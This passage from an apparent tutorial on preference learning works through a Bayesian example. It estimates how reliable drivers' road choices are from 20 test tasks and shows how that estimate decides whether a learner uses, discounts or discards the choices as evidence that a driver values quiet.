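Suppose the drivers choose the right road in 14 of the 20 tasks. Starting from a uniform prior over reliability, the estimate is

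$$\frac{14 + 1}{20 + 2} \approx 0.68$$

After one new back-road trip, the probability that the driver values quiet is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.68}{0.2 \times 0.68 + 0.8 \times 0.32} \approx 0.35$$

This is below one half, so the learner should still recommend the motorway. There is about an 11% chance that the true reliability is above 0.8, but for a single trip the recommendation depends only on the average estimate.

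**5. Use, weaken or discard the behaviour.** With the 80% prior, the decision depends on the number of correct choices:

| Correct choices out of 20 | Estimated reliability | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 20 | 0.82 to 0.95 | Use it: even one trip can override the prior |
| 11 to 16 | 0.55 to 0.77 | Weaken it: one trip can't override the prior, but several may |
| 10 or fewer | 0.50 or less | Discard it, and choose a fallback |

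Twenty tasks are enough to catch most dangerous cases. Drivers who are 60% reliable would make at least 17 correct choices only 1.6% of the time. The test wrongly fails good drivers more often, since those who are 90% reliable would make fewer than 17 correct choices about 13% of the time.

With 14 correct choices in the 20 tasks, the designer should give the behaviour less weight. Raising the learner's likelihoods to a power of 0.35 makes it treat each trip as 68% reliable instead of 90%. Alternatively, the learner can average over the reliabilities that are still plausible after the 20 tasks. A second back-road trip by the same driver then raises the probability that she values quiet to 0.52, just enough to change the recommendation. This assumes that her mistakes on the two trips are independent.

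The designer should also check whether the mistakes are evenly split between the two goals. Suppose the drivers chose correctly in all ten tasks that asked for quiet, but in only four of the ten that asked for speed. The total is still 14, but drivers often take the back road even when they want to save time, so a back-road trip is weaker evidence that they value quiet. A learner that estimates the two error rates separately needs four back-road trips in a row to override the prior instead of two.
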